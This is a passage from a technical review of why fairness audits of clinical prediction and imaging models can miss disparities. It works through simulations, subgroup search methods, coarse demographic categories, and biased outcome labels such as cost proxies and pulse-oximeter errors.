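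With the correct proxy columns, the check gave the right answer in all 144 cases, which covered 16 diseases, three cohorts per disease and three conditions (a model-driven disparity, wrong outcomes or neither). The researchers then planted 48 model-driven disparities and gave the check unrelated columns. It identified none of them as model-driven, reporting "no material disparity" in 36 cases and attributing the disparity to the recorded outcomes in the other 12. Those 12 results would lead a hospital to look for documentation errors when the fault was in the model. Nothing in the output indicated that the columns were wrong.

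The check also did poorly when both causes were present, because it can return only one answer. It attributed the problem to the model in 21 of 48 cases and to the recorded outcomes in the other 27. It still detected a problem in all 48.

The check also needs a matching cohort without a disparity. The researchers could generate one because they controlled the program, but a hospital has no such copy of its own patients. The perfect score therefore shows only that the check can work under ideal conditions, but the failure with the wrong columns could easily occur in practice. Roy and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the proxy columns before the audit, justify them from medical knowledge and print them beside the verdict.

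### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson tested a method that searches for affected groups without a list from the auditor. Their unfairness tree divides patients step by step into groups for whom the model's calibration differs:

1. For each feature, such as age, sort the patients by its value. At every value, compute the share of all outcomes that occurred among patients up to that point, and the share of all predicted risk that belongs to them.
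2. Record the largest difference between the two shares.
3. Shuffle the outcomes and scores among the patients 500 times, keeping each outcome with its score, and count how often chance produces a difference as large.
4. Choose the feature with the strongest evidence. If it is significant after a correction for the number of features, split the patients at the value where the difference is largest, and repeat the procedure in each part.

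A tree with no splits is an empty result. In the earlier readmission example, the model correctly predicted 200 returns in group A but predicted only 80 of the 100 in group B. Group B had 33.3% of the returns but 28.6% of the predicted risk, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. With enough patients, the tree would split between the two groups.

If the model had predicted only 160 returns in group A, it would have predicted a fifth too few in both groups, but both shares for group B would be 33.3% and the tree would not split. Neher and Wolfson designed the method to ignore errors that affect everyone in the same proportion, so an empty tree is not evidence that the predicted risks are correct.

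The simulations used datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 patients, with eight continuous features and two yes-or-no features. Some simulations introduced miscalibration by raising the model's scores for patients with either of the yes-or-no features, and most of all for patients with both. A patient with both features and a true risk of 30% would get a score of about 41% in the "large" condition and about 33% in the "small" condition. Other simulations raised the scores only of patients who would have the event, or only of those who would not. Every combination was run 500 times.

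The table shows how often the tree made at least one split with 1,000 patients.

| Scores raised for | Small | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the affected groups | 11% | 36% | 94% |
| Only those without the event | 9% | 21% | 63% |
| Only those with the event | 6% | 9% | 17% |

Without a planted disparity, the tree split in 4.8% of runs, close to the intended 5%. Given these rates, if a hospital thought there was a 30% chance of a large miscalibration like the planted one, an empty tree would lower that to about 3%. For a small miscalibration, the chance would fall only from 30% to 29%.

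The tree performed worst when only patients with the event received higher scores. This change makes the model better at telling high-risk from low-risk patients in the affected groups. In the large condition, the AUC was about 12% higher for patients with both features than for patients with neither. Patients with neither feature are therefore at a disadvantage, but a calibration test has little power to detect it. Users can also set the tree to compare sensitivity, but Neher and Wolfson simulated only the calibration version.

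Identifying the affected patients was also harder than detecting that something was wrong. The tree identified at least one of the two responsible features in 6.0% of runs when miscalibration was small and in 92.4% when it was large. It identified the combination of both features in 0.8% and 29.2% of runs, respectively. So even when the disparity was large, a hospital would usually not have learned that patients with both features were worst off. Larger datasets improved the results, but combinations mostly remained harder to identify than single features.

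These simulations favor the method in two ways. First, the affected groups are large. Each yes-or-no feature applies to half the patients and about 30% have both, so a dataset of 1,000 patients includes about 300 from the worst-served group. A subgroup of one in twenty would have 50. Second, treatment and outcomes follow simple mathematical rules that standard statistical models can fit exactly, and doctors' decisions probably don't.

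Holstege and colleagues checked their rule of testing clusters on data not used to find them by running 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 people in five clusters. Even with no planted difference, the clusters appeared to differ on the data used to find them, but not on the held-out data. Correcting for the number of clusters kept the rate of false flags within 5% but made the test miss planted differences more often.

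### Searches in medical images

Images have no columns, such as age or diagnosis, for splitting patients into groups. Search methods for images therefore use a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers. They then look for clusters of images on which the audited model makes many errors. Researchers call this slice discovery.

In *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). To plant groups on which a model would perform poorly, they made one type of image rare in the training data, gave one type wrong labels more often, or linked the condition to something irrelevant. The last method imitates a known failure in which models that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on the chest drain used to treat them, and so miss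 patients who don't yet have a drain.

Eyuboglu and colleagues' search method, Domino, identified the planted group in 36% of settings, while earlier methods identified it in no more than 23%. Such methods usually return a list of clusters whether or not anything is wrong, so when they miss the planted group, the reviewer still gets a list rather than an empty result. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give users a "false sense of security".

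Their measure of success is also lenient. It counts how many of the ten images that best fit a cluster belong to the planted group, so a cluster can get a perfect score and still leave out most of the group. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a newer search method, uses the same measure but adds one for the whole cluster.

Domino did better on medical data when Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated the model's predictions instead of training a real model. On average, 77% of the top ten chest X-rays and 70% of the top ten EEGs belonged to the planted group, compared with 57% for photographs. The simulated errors outside the planted group were random, so there were probably no other weak groups for Domino to find instead.

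Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of colored shapes and trained models to recognize whether a picture contained a square. They mislabeled the training pictures that had certain combinations, such as a square together with a circle, so that the models learned to fail on them. The models were almost always wrong in these planted groups and about 99% accurate on other pictures. The researchers set a stricter standard for counting a planted group as found. The search's clusters had to cover at least 80% of the group, counting only clusters in which at least 80% of the pictures came from that group. In a second test with real photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

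| Search method | Planted groups found, shapes | Planted groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

PlaneSpot is the researchers' own method. Even with the easier thresholds, every method found far fewer groups in photographs than in images of shapes. The methods also found a smaller share of the weak groups when a model had several, often because they merged two groups into one cluster. Most methods had more trouble finding narrowly defined groups.

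Real use would probably be harder still. Before the test on shapes, Plumb and colleagues adjusted each method's settings on 20 models whose weak groups they knew. A hospital cannot do this for its own model. They also consider it an open question whether weaknesses caused by wrong labels resemble naturally occurring ones.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a comparison of named groups and a cluster search on chest X-rays. The two planted marks were a hospital tag in one corner and bright vertical lines. In the training images, each mark appeared in 80% of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart and in 20% of the others, so the model could use the marks as a shortcut. In the test images, the marks were equally common in X-rays with and without an enlarged heart.

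The researchers then assumed that the auditor knew about the lines but not the tag. Comparing images with and without lines revealed a gap but not the much larger one that the tag caused. The cluster search, which had no information about either mark, separated all four combinations of tag and lines.

Bissoto and colleagues call this experiment a sanity check, and they designed the marks to influence the model strongly. It shows that a search can find a disparity that a comparison of named groups misses, but not how often it would do so when the differences are subtler. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the search also returned a cluster that matched none of the planted groups. This was not necessarily a false positive, because real X-rays may contain other groups on which the model performs poorly.

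### Which disparities audits find and miss

In these tests, audits reliably found disparities that were severe, affected a large or very distinct group, and showed up in the features and metric the audit used. Detection fell sharply when one of these conditions was missing. The unfairness tree missed most moderate miscalibration even with 300 badly served patients. The mechanism check failed completely on disparities it had identified perfectly, solely because it was given different columns.

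Several methods had trouble with combinations of features. The unfairness tree often found one of the two responsible features but not both, and most of the image searches did worse on groups defined by more features. The comparison of named groups in chest X-rays had the same problem, because the larger gap depended on a mark that was not on the auditor's list. An empty result is therefore weakest as evidence about small groups defined by several attributes, where audits also have the least statistical power.

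The detection rates can't be ranked because the researchers defined success differently. The unfairness tree succeeded if it made any split, even on an irrelevant feature. Domino succeeded if it found a cluster whose ten best examples came mostly from the right group. In the test on shapes, success meant finding most of the group.

A hospital can measure the detection rate of its own audit in a similar way. It can copy its audit data, lower the model's scores by a known amount for patients in a chosen group, and run the complete audit on many random samples of the patients. The share of runs in which the audit flags that group, minus the share in which it does so without the change, shows how well the audit detects a disparity of that size. For a simple comparison of sensitivity, the result should be close to what the power formula gives. For a cluster search, the hospital has few other ways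 to get an estimate for its own patients. The test assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it cannot reveal whether they measure health poorly for one of the groups.

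## Re-analyses of patient records: groups the audit did not examine

When an audit of real patient records flags no disparity, researchers can repeat it on the same patients and compare other groups. If the second audit flags a disparity, the first one missed it because of the groups its auditor chose.

### The groups that auditors usually compare

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. Some studies compared patients by more than one kind of variable: 90% used demographic variables, 19% socioeconomic ones such as income or insurance, 14% clinical ones such as type of cancer, and 5% institutional ones such as the make of scanner. The most common variables were sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%). Only 36% of studies compared age groups,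 although the chest X-ray studies described below found large gaps by age. The sample came from a search of one database for the phrase "bias mitigation", so it shows what researchers publish, and hospitals' own audits may differ.

The same researchers interviewed patients, doctors and developers about three AI tools that Stanford Health Care was considering, and asked who might be more likely to be harmed. The answers suggested 11 groups, most of them socioeconomic or clinical. Four came from the discussion of a readmission model. These groups are candidates for an audit, but interviews do not measure errors and so cannot prove disparities. An auditor who compared patients only by sex and race would not have examined most of these groups.

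### Coarse and missing categories

Even an auditor who compares patients by race has to decide which categories to use. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a survey of 60 papers on algorithmic fairness. The papers used 14 different schemes for race, none of which matched the US census. Mahamadou and colleagues also cite evidence that small changes in the definitions can double a measured disparity.

Broad categories can hide a disparity completely. Suppose a hospital has a single category for Asian patients, with 100 cases of the condition, and the model catches 80 of them. Sensitivity is 80%, exactly as in other patients, and the audit is empty. But the category combines two communities. In the larger one the model catches 68 of 80 cases (85%), and in the smaller one 12 of 20 (60%). These numbers are invented, but Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues reported the same problem in a 2023 study whose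 title gives the finding: *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*. (*Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (2024) cites it.)

Finer categories would not fully solve the hospital's problem. With 20 cases and 950 in the comparison group, a test would detect a true gap of 20 points only about 44% of the time, so researchers often merge small categories or leave them out. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients when they analyzed intensive care records, and give Guatemalan and Honduran patients as an example. This makes the statistics more stable, but an empty result then doesn't apply to Guatemalan patients as a separate group.

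Some patients have no recorded demographic category, and they differ systematically from other patients. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019) used the records of 129,633 Stanford inpatients and found elevated mortality in the small group whose race was unknown. One possible reason is that staff cannot ask a patient who arrives unconscious. An auditor who drops these patients removes a group with a higher death rate from the audit.

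In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) treated records with missing data as a separate group. They tested a model that uses ambulance records from a German emergency department to sort patients by urgency. It recognized 86% of the most urgent cases overall, but only 67% of those with no recorded age. A comparison of age groups would have left these patients out.

### Combinations of attributes

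The best-known study of combined groups in medical imaging is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained neural networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays and measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is how often the model labeled an X-ray "no finding" when it showed signs of disease.

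In the largest collection, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher for Hispanic women than for white women, and highest for people under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not always fare worst, so an auditor can't infer the result for a combined group from the results for each group separately. The researchers left out groups with 15 or fewer members, so the study doesn't show whether a disparity exists for them.

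The other two collections recorded only age and sex, so no audit of them could have compared patients by race or insurance. One came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. In that collection, men and people over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, although the estimate for people over 80 was based on very few X-rays. An auditor who relied on this collection might have looked for the problem in the wrong group.

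These models are old, but newer ones show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points, with more than 25,000 examples in each group. Chance cannot explain a gap that large in groups of that size. A comparison of men with women would have missed it, because it would have averaged over women of all ages.

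Roller and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts death in intensive care. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model flags most of the patients who die with few false alarms.

| Patients | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| All | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.57 |
| White patients | 0.62 |
| Black patients | 0.45 |
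| Black women | 0.36 |

The difference between white and Black patients was significant, but the difference between men and women was not, so an audit by sex alone would have been empty. The figures probably overstate the model's weakness for Black patients, because this measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer, and 9% of Black patients died compared with 13% of all patients. The AUC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall.

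### Clinical subtypes

Patients can also differ in their illness or treatment in ways that no demographic comparison would reveal. Roller and colleagues tested a model that predicts kidney transplant failure and found an AUC of 0.98 for patients with living donors and 0.93 for those with deceased donors. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite an analysis in which a commercial sepsis model performed worse in hospitals whose patients had more cancer and other illnesses.

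A single outcome label may cover several diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compared the patients whom their models had wrongly labeled "no finding" with sick patients in general. The missed patients were more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A model could therefore have equal sensitivity for "any disease" in men and women and still miss lesions far more often than fluid in both. An auditor would see this only by grouping the sick patients by diagnosis.

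There are too many such divisions for anyone to list, which is the main argument for letting an algorithm search for them.

### How a cluster search works

Holstege and colleagues used hierarchical bias-aware clustering, a method first developed for recommendation systems, in their audit of the Dutch student-finance algorithm. That audit lies outside health care, but it is useful here because the researchers could compare the clusters with demographic data. The method needs a set of features for each person and a bias metric, a number such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. It works as follows:

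1. Put everyone in the search data into one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, take the one in which the bias metric varies most, and split it into two sets of people with similar features.
3. Compare the average metric in the two halves with the average in the original cluster. Keep the split if at least one half is as high as the original and both halves reach the minimum size.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to split.
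5. Assign each person in the held-out data to the cluster with the nearest center, and test whether the metric in each cluster differs from that of everyone else.

The comparison in step 3 can never fail, because the average of the whole lies between the averages of its two halves. Only the minimum size stops the splitting. The metric determines which cluster to split next, but where the cut falls depends only on how similar people's features are.

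The City of Amsterdam, which tested the same method for its own algorithms, added the errors to the list of features so that they would influence the cut. This created a new problem, which is how much weight to give the errors. With too much weight, the search produces clusters of misclassified people who have nothing else in common, and with too little, it ignores the errors.

### What the Dutch audit could check

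The differences between the three clusters persisted in the held-out data, where the algorithm had rated 49% of the 6,914 students in the worst-affected cluster as high-risk, compared with 14% of other students. The researchers repeated the search on students from 2019 and found two clusters, with high-risk rates of 46% and 17%. An estimated 36% of students in the first cluster and 14% in the second had a non-European migration background. The method thus found the disadvantaged group twice without using any data on migration.

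The conditions were unusually favorable, however. The Dutch algorithm was a simple points system based mainly on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. The search used these same three features, so it could be expected to separate students with high scores from those with low ones. A hospital model may use hundreds of inputs, and the feature that distinguishes the badly served patients may not be among them.

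In their audit, Holstege and colleagues left out 34,050 students from 2014, mostly because the algorithm had no distance for them and gave them no risk rating. They also compared ratings rather than errors, because they knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students. A hospital that wants to compare missed cases needs the outcome for every patient in the search.

### Where a search can lose a disparity

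Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients, uses 80% of them for the search, and holds out 20% for testing. The model makes an error for 40% of the patients in a group of 300 and for 15% of the others. The search data includes 240 members of the group, and the held-out data includes 60. The minimum cluster size is 500, which allows up to 16 clusters. The table shows what happens to the group, calculated with the large-sample formula for two proportions. The first row assumes that the hospital lowers the minimum size enough for the group to form its own cluster.

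| Where the group ends up | Error rate in the cluster | Chance of a flag, one test | Chance of a flag, corrected for 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a cluster of its own | 40% | 98% | 83% |
| Together in a cluster of 500 | 27% | 84% | 50% |
| Half in each of two clusters of 500 | 21% | 32% for each | 7% for each |
| Spread evenly over all clusters | 16% | 5% | 0.3% |

The last row shows the effect of a missing feature. If the group consists of patients who need an interpreter, and the features include neither language nor anything related to it, the search cannot group these patients together. Every cluster then has nearly the same error rate, and any cluster the search flags is a false positive.

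The third row can result from the distance measure. For categorical features, Holstege and colleagues measure distance by counting the features on which two people differ. With 90 features, two patients who differ only in their need for an interpreter match on 89, so the search treats them as almost identical and may split the patients by something else. The results also depend on the clustering method. In the City of Amsterdam's experiments, a method that looks for dense regions in the data found the largest disparities in synthetic data, while k-means, which groups people around central points, found the largest in real data.

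Because of the minimum size, the group shares a cluster with 260 other patients, which lowers the measured error rate from 40% to 27%. The minimum can also end the search too early. If a split would make one half too small, Holstege and colleagues' procedure rejects the split and does not try that cluster again, although a different split might have worked.

The held-out split leaves only 60 members of the group to test, and correcting for 16 clusters then lowers the chance of a flag in every row.

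Even if the search isolates the group perfectly, comparing overall error rates can fail to flag it. If the model misses more sick patients in the group but raises fewer false alarms, the two differences can cancel out. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this combination in their X-ray models, where the groups with the most underdiagnosis generally had the least overdiagnosis. The hospital could search by sensitivity instead, but if one patient in ten has the condition, the held-out data would contain only about six patients from the group who have it.

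### SLOGAN on intensive care patients

In *Auditing Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning for Health with Severity-based LOGAN*, Ovalle, Dev and colleagues (2022) developed SLOGAN, a method that searches for clusters of patients within which a model is much less accurate for one named group than for another. It is also designed to make the two groups in each cluster similar in severity of illness, so that a gap in accuracy is less likely to come from one group being sicker.

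One re-analysis tested a model that predicts death in hospital on clusters of patients, using 309 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records. A cluster was flagged if accuracy differed by at least ten percentage points between the groups being compared. Over all patients, the model was 75.0% accurate for people with diabetes and 84.1% for people without, a gap of 9.1 points, which is just too small to be flagged. In one cluster, however, the figures were 54.5% and 91.7%, a gap of 37.1 points. Patients in this cluster had more chronic illnesses besides diabetes than those in the other clusters, and fewer of them spoke English.

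The result also depended on the search method. When Ovalle and colleagues compared men with women and English speakers with others, ordinary k-means clustering flagged nothing, but SLOGAN flagged clusters in both comparisons, with average gaps of about 30 to 40 points. The researchers warn that a search that flags no clusters does not rule out unfair outcomes.

These gaps are weak evidence of real disparities. The two accuracy figures for the diabetes cluster are consistent with 6 correct predictions out of 11 and 11 out of 12, and all flagged clusters in that comparison together contained about 48 patients. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, which assumes that the auditor chose the cluster in advance. But SLOGAN searches for large gaps, and the researchers tuned it to find the largest ones and reported no test on held-out patients. The study is better evidence that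 empty results depend on the search method than that the model fails people with diabetes.

### AFISP on a deterioration model

Subbaswamy and colleagues had about 200 times as many records, from five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. Their method, AFISP, starts from the patients for whom the model does worst:

1. Choose features that may define a subgroup. The researchers chose 91, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex and circumstances of admission.
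2. Find the worst-served 10% of patients, or some other share, as far as these features can identify them. Repeat this for different shares and plot the model's performance.
3. Take the largest share for which performance falls below an acceptable level, and find simple rules of up to three features that describe the patients in it.
4. Test each rule, correct for the number of tests, and discard rules with small effects.

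The model's AUC was 0.986 for all patients but 0.919 for the worst-served 5%. Of the 13 subgroups, the two with the lowest AUCs were patients with both anemia and an unspecified lung disease (0.81, 562 patients) and patients with lung disease and a low blood oxygen level (0.82, 310 patients). The AUC also depended on which conditions occurred together, at 0.91 for sepsis alone but 0.85 for sepsis with anemia.

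Some of this drop may come from the patients rather than the model, because it is harder to rank people by risk when nearly all of them are very ill. But training the model on more patients from the subgroup where it performed worst improved its performance there considerably. At least part of the gap was therefore a fault in the model that an audit should have found.

AFISP can miss subgroups. An exhaustive search of all 34,716 combinations of up to two features flagged 748, including the 13 that AFISP found, though many of the 748 described nearly the same patients. In a simulation with a planted subgroup, AFISP found the subgroup in 83% of runs and the exhaustive search found it in 95%. However, exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

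If AFISP found nothing, the curve in step 2 would be nearly flat, which would show only that the 91 features do not identify a badly served group. Race and insurance were not among the types of feature the researchers listed, so a flat curve would not have ruled out disparities by race or insurance unless these closely tracked the other features. The researchers also point out that the method cannot find a group that is absent from the data. If hardly any patients in the records have HIV, the search will not reveal that the model fails people with HIV.

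### Different metrics, different groups

Neher and Wolfson applied their unfairness tree, described earlier, to 30,510 heart-attack patients from GUSTO-I, an international drug trial of the early 1990s. They used 20% of the patients to fit six models that predict death within 30 days, 60% to search for subgroups and the remaining 20% to check the results. The six models had similar overall AUCs, between 0.78 and 0.82.

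The researchers ran the search three times for each model, with a different metric each time. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure appeared in the trees for all three metrics. The other features depended on the metric:

- For calibration, the trees also used whether the patient was in the US, how long chest pain lasted, the location of the heart attack and earlier cardiovascular disease.
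- For sensitivity, they used mainly the four shared features.
- For precision, the share of flagged patients who died, they added features such as height and earlier heart attacks, though less consistently across models.

One of the models considerably underestimated the risk of 5,013 patients outside the US whose chest pain had lasted more than an hour and who had no earlier cardiovascular disease. A hospital that searched only by sensitivity would have learned little about the role of country. The group is one of the largest in the data, but hardly any auditor would have listed it as a group to check. Most subgroups in the calibration trees combined three or more features.

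The candidate features did not include race, income or insurance, so even if all 18 trees had been empty, they would not have provided direct evidence about any of these.

### Differences in how the data were collected

Drenkow and colleagues audited datasets instead of models. Their method, G-AUDIT, looks for shortcuts, which are attributes that a model could use to guess the answer without learning anything about the disease. It scores each recorded attribute on utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer, and detectability is how well a neural network or similar model can predict the attribute from the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

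In a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the task was to tell malignant from benign. The table shows five of the attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size probably reveal which clinic or camera a photograph came from. The networks could detect them even after the researchers cropped and resized all images to the same format. If a clinic that treats mostly cancer patients uses a particular camera, a model can learn to associate that camera with cancer. The model will do well on test images from the same clinics, and an audit by age and sex may find nothing wrong, but the model may fail at a hospital with different cameras. Drenkow and colleagues estimated that a fully visible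 shortcut of similar strength could lower the AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case.

The other datasets gave similar results. In two of three tasks that involved recognizing stigmatizing language in doctors' notes, the medical specialty was more informative about the answer than race or sex. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading.

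A low score does not mean that a model treats the groups equally. The utility of 0.000 for skin color means that knowing a patient's skin color barely helps predict whether a lesion in this collection is malignant. A model trained on few images of dark skin could still miss more cancers on dark skin. The specialty result is similarly limited. The obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty may still treat patients differently by sex and race, as the researchers point out. G-AUDIT can also only test recorded attributes, and the researchers excluded photographs with any missing values.

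### Do wide searches find only noise?

A search through thousands of possible combinations will always find some patients for whom the model did badly by chance. This is a serious problem when a gap is measured on the same data used to find it, as Holstege and colleagues' simulations confirmed. The same problem may affect SLOGAN's clusters of about two dozen patients.

The objection is much weaker for larger groups that researchers have checked on new patients. Neher and Wolfson measured each subgroup's gap in the search data and again in roughly 6,100 patients they had set aside. The two measurements agreed closely for all three metrics, though the effect of small subgroups on the agreement varied by metric and model. The researchers recommend a minimum of about 50 patients per subgroup. The gap in the main Dutch cluster was also large in held-out data. The test of AFISP's subgroups was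 weaker because Subbaswamy and colleagues had no patients from another hospital network. But each subgroup had more than 300 patients, and the gaps were so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

This evidence supports the groups that a search flags, but it does not show that the search found every group. The safeguards against noise also make the search less sensitive, as the 300-patient example showed. If a cluster looks bad in the search data but the test on held-out patients does not confirm the problem, a hospital should not count the cluster as cleared. The hospital can record the cluster's definition and test it on future patients. A single group named in advance needs no correction for multiple tests, so if the true accuracy were 70% for people with diabetes in SLOGAN's worst cluster and 90% for the others, about 60 new patients from each group would be enough to detect the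 gap with 80% power.

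## Re-analyses of patient records: wrong outcomes and wrong metrics

An audit can include plenty of patients, compare the right groups and still miss a disparity. This happens when the recorded outcome measures health less well in one group than in another, or when the disparity does not affect the chosen metric.

### Cost in place of illness

Health systems and insurers in the US use commercial risk models to select patients with complex health needs for extra help. These models score about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates cited in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined one model that affected millions of patients and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, based on signs of uncontrolled illness.

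The model predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy label for illness, because sicker people generally need more care. But Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on White patients who are equally ill. The table shows the effect with invented figures.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of care per chronic illness | $4,000 | $3,000 |
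| Predicted cost with three illnesses | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Actual cost with three illnesses | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Illnesses needed to reach $12,000 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A White patient then qualifies with three illnesses, but a Black patient needs four. This can happen even if the model does not use race, because earlier bills already reflect the difference in access. Every prediction in the table is correct, so an audit against cost would find perfect calibration and sensitivity in both groups. But an audit against illness would find that the program admits every White patient with three illnesses and no Black patient with three.

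The real model was imperfect, but cost appeared to be an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used the same data to compare models that predict three different outcomes: total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. The models had similar predictive power, but the two that predicted cost were biased against Black patients. They call this "performance-invariant bias" because comparing performance between groups does not reveal it.

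Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who compared scores with illness would easily detect a disparity of that size in any large dataset.

Whether cost is the wrong outcome depends on the model's purpose. An insurer that wants to forecast next year's budget should predict cost, and for that purpose the model's clean audit would be correct. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also points out that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical center and may not apply elsewhere. The size of the disparity surely varies between hospitals, but the mechanism needs only a model that predicts cost and a group that gets less care for the same illness.

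### Errors in the measuring device

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Low blood oxygen that the oximeter fails to show is called occult hypoxemia. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, reports that occult hypoxemia is three times as common in Black patients as in White patients, and that this matters for every AI model that uses oxygen readings as an input.

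It matters even more when the oximeter also measures the outcome. A hypothetical model uses earlier readings to predict which patients' oxygen will drop. An arterial blood test, which is more accurate than the oximeter, shows low oxygen in 100 White patients and 100 Black patients. The oximeter misses 10 of the White patients and 30 of the Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
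| Low oxygen in the arterial test | 100 | 100 |
| Low oxygen on the oximeter | 90 | 70 |
| – flagged by the model | 72 | 56 |
| Sensitivity against the oximeter | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity against the arterial test | 72% | 56% |

The last row assumes that the model flags no patients whose readings look normal, which is plausible because the model relies on those readings. An audit that checks the model against oximeter readings finds equal sensitivity between groups. The true gap in sensitivity is 16 percentage points, but the audit does not detect it because the same error affects both the model's input and the outcome used to check the model.

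The hospital could repeat the audit with arterial tests, but only for patients who had one. If doctors order the test mainly when the oximeter reading is worrying, this audit will also leave out most of the patients whom the oximeter misses. For a reliable answer, the hospital would need arterial tests from patients selected regardless of their oximeter readings.

### Diseases that nobody looked for

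A disease appears in a patient's hospital records only if someone looked for it. When doctors test one group less often, more of that group's sick patients therefore appear healthy in the records. These missed diagnoses can make a model look better for that group.

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with a disease. Doctors test the first group thoroughly and diagnose all 100. In the second group, they test only patients with obvious symptoms and diagnose 60.

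| | Tested thoroughly | Tested less |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 100 | 60 |
| – flagged by the model | 80 | 54 |
| Not diagnosed | 0 | 40 |
| – flagged by the model | 0 | 6 |
| Sensitivity in the records | 80% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

The model relies on the same symptoms that lead doctors to order a test, so it finds the diagnosed patients easily and misses most of the undiagnosed ones. Its sensitivity for the group tested less appears 10 points higher in the records but is actually 20 points lower among everyone who has the disease. The model correctly flagged six undiagnosed patients, but the audit counts them as false alarms.

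The result depends on how doctors choose whom to test. If they had tested 60% of the second group at random, the diagnosed patients would be typical of all patients with the disease, and the recorded sensitivity would be close to the true 60%. But 24 of the 40 undiagnosed patients would count as false alarms, and the model would seem to overestimate the group's risk. An auditor who lowered the group's scores to correct this would cause more missed cases.

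Obermeyer and colleagues' approach could have the same problem to the extent that it relies on diagnoses. If doctors diagnosed a smaller share of Black patients' illnesses than of white patients', the measured gap in illness at a given score would be smaller than the real one.

Errors in outcome labels are not always more common in the groups an auditor cares about. Gulamali and colleagues cite another team's check of chest X-ray labels, in which wrong "no finding" labels were about equally common across race and sex but more common in patients over 80. If this also holds for the collections that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used, wrong labels probably don't explain the gaps they found by race, but their estimates for the oldest patients are less certain.

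### Methods that search for biased outcomes

An auditor who suspects that the recorded outcome is wrong will find it hard to test without collecting a better one. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that many causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so the data alone generally cannot show which is right. For example, a low rate of diagnosis can mean little disease or little testing. Pfohl and colleagues similarly conclude that an auditor cannot detect errors from biased measurement in the recorded data without knowing something about how the bias arose.

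Two recent methods work around this with extra assumptions. Gulamali and colleagues' method, AEquity, assumes that a good label picks out similar patients in both groups:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group. For the cost data, they used 1,024 patients.
2. Label the patients by each candidate outcome, such as high cost or many chronic conditions.
3. Train a neural network to compress and reconstruct the records of each group, and observe how quickly its errors fall as the number of patients grows.
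4. Convert this into an estimate of how much data the network needs for each group, and prefer the outcome for which the groups differ least.

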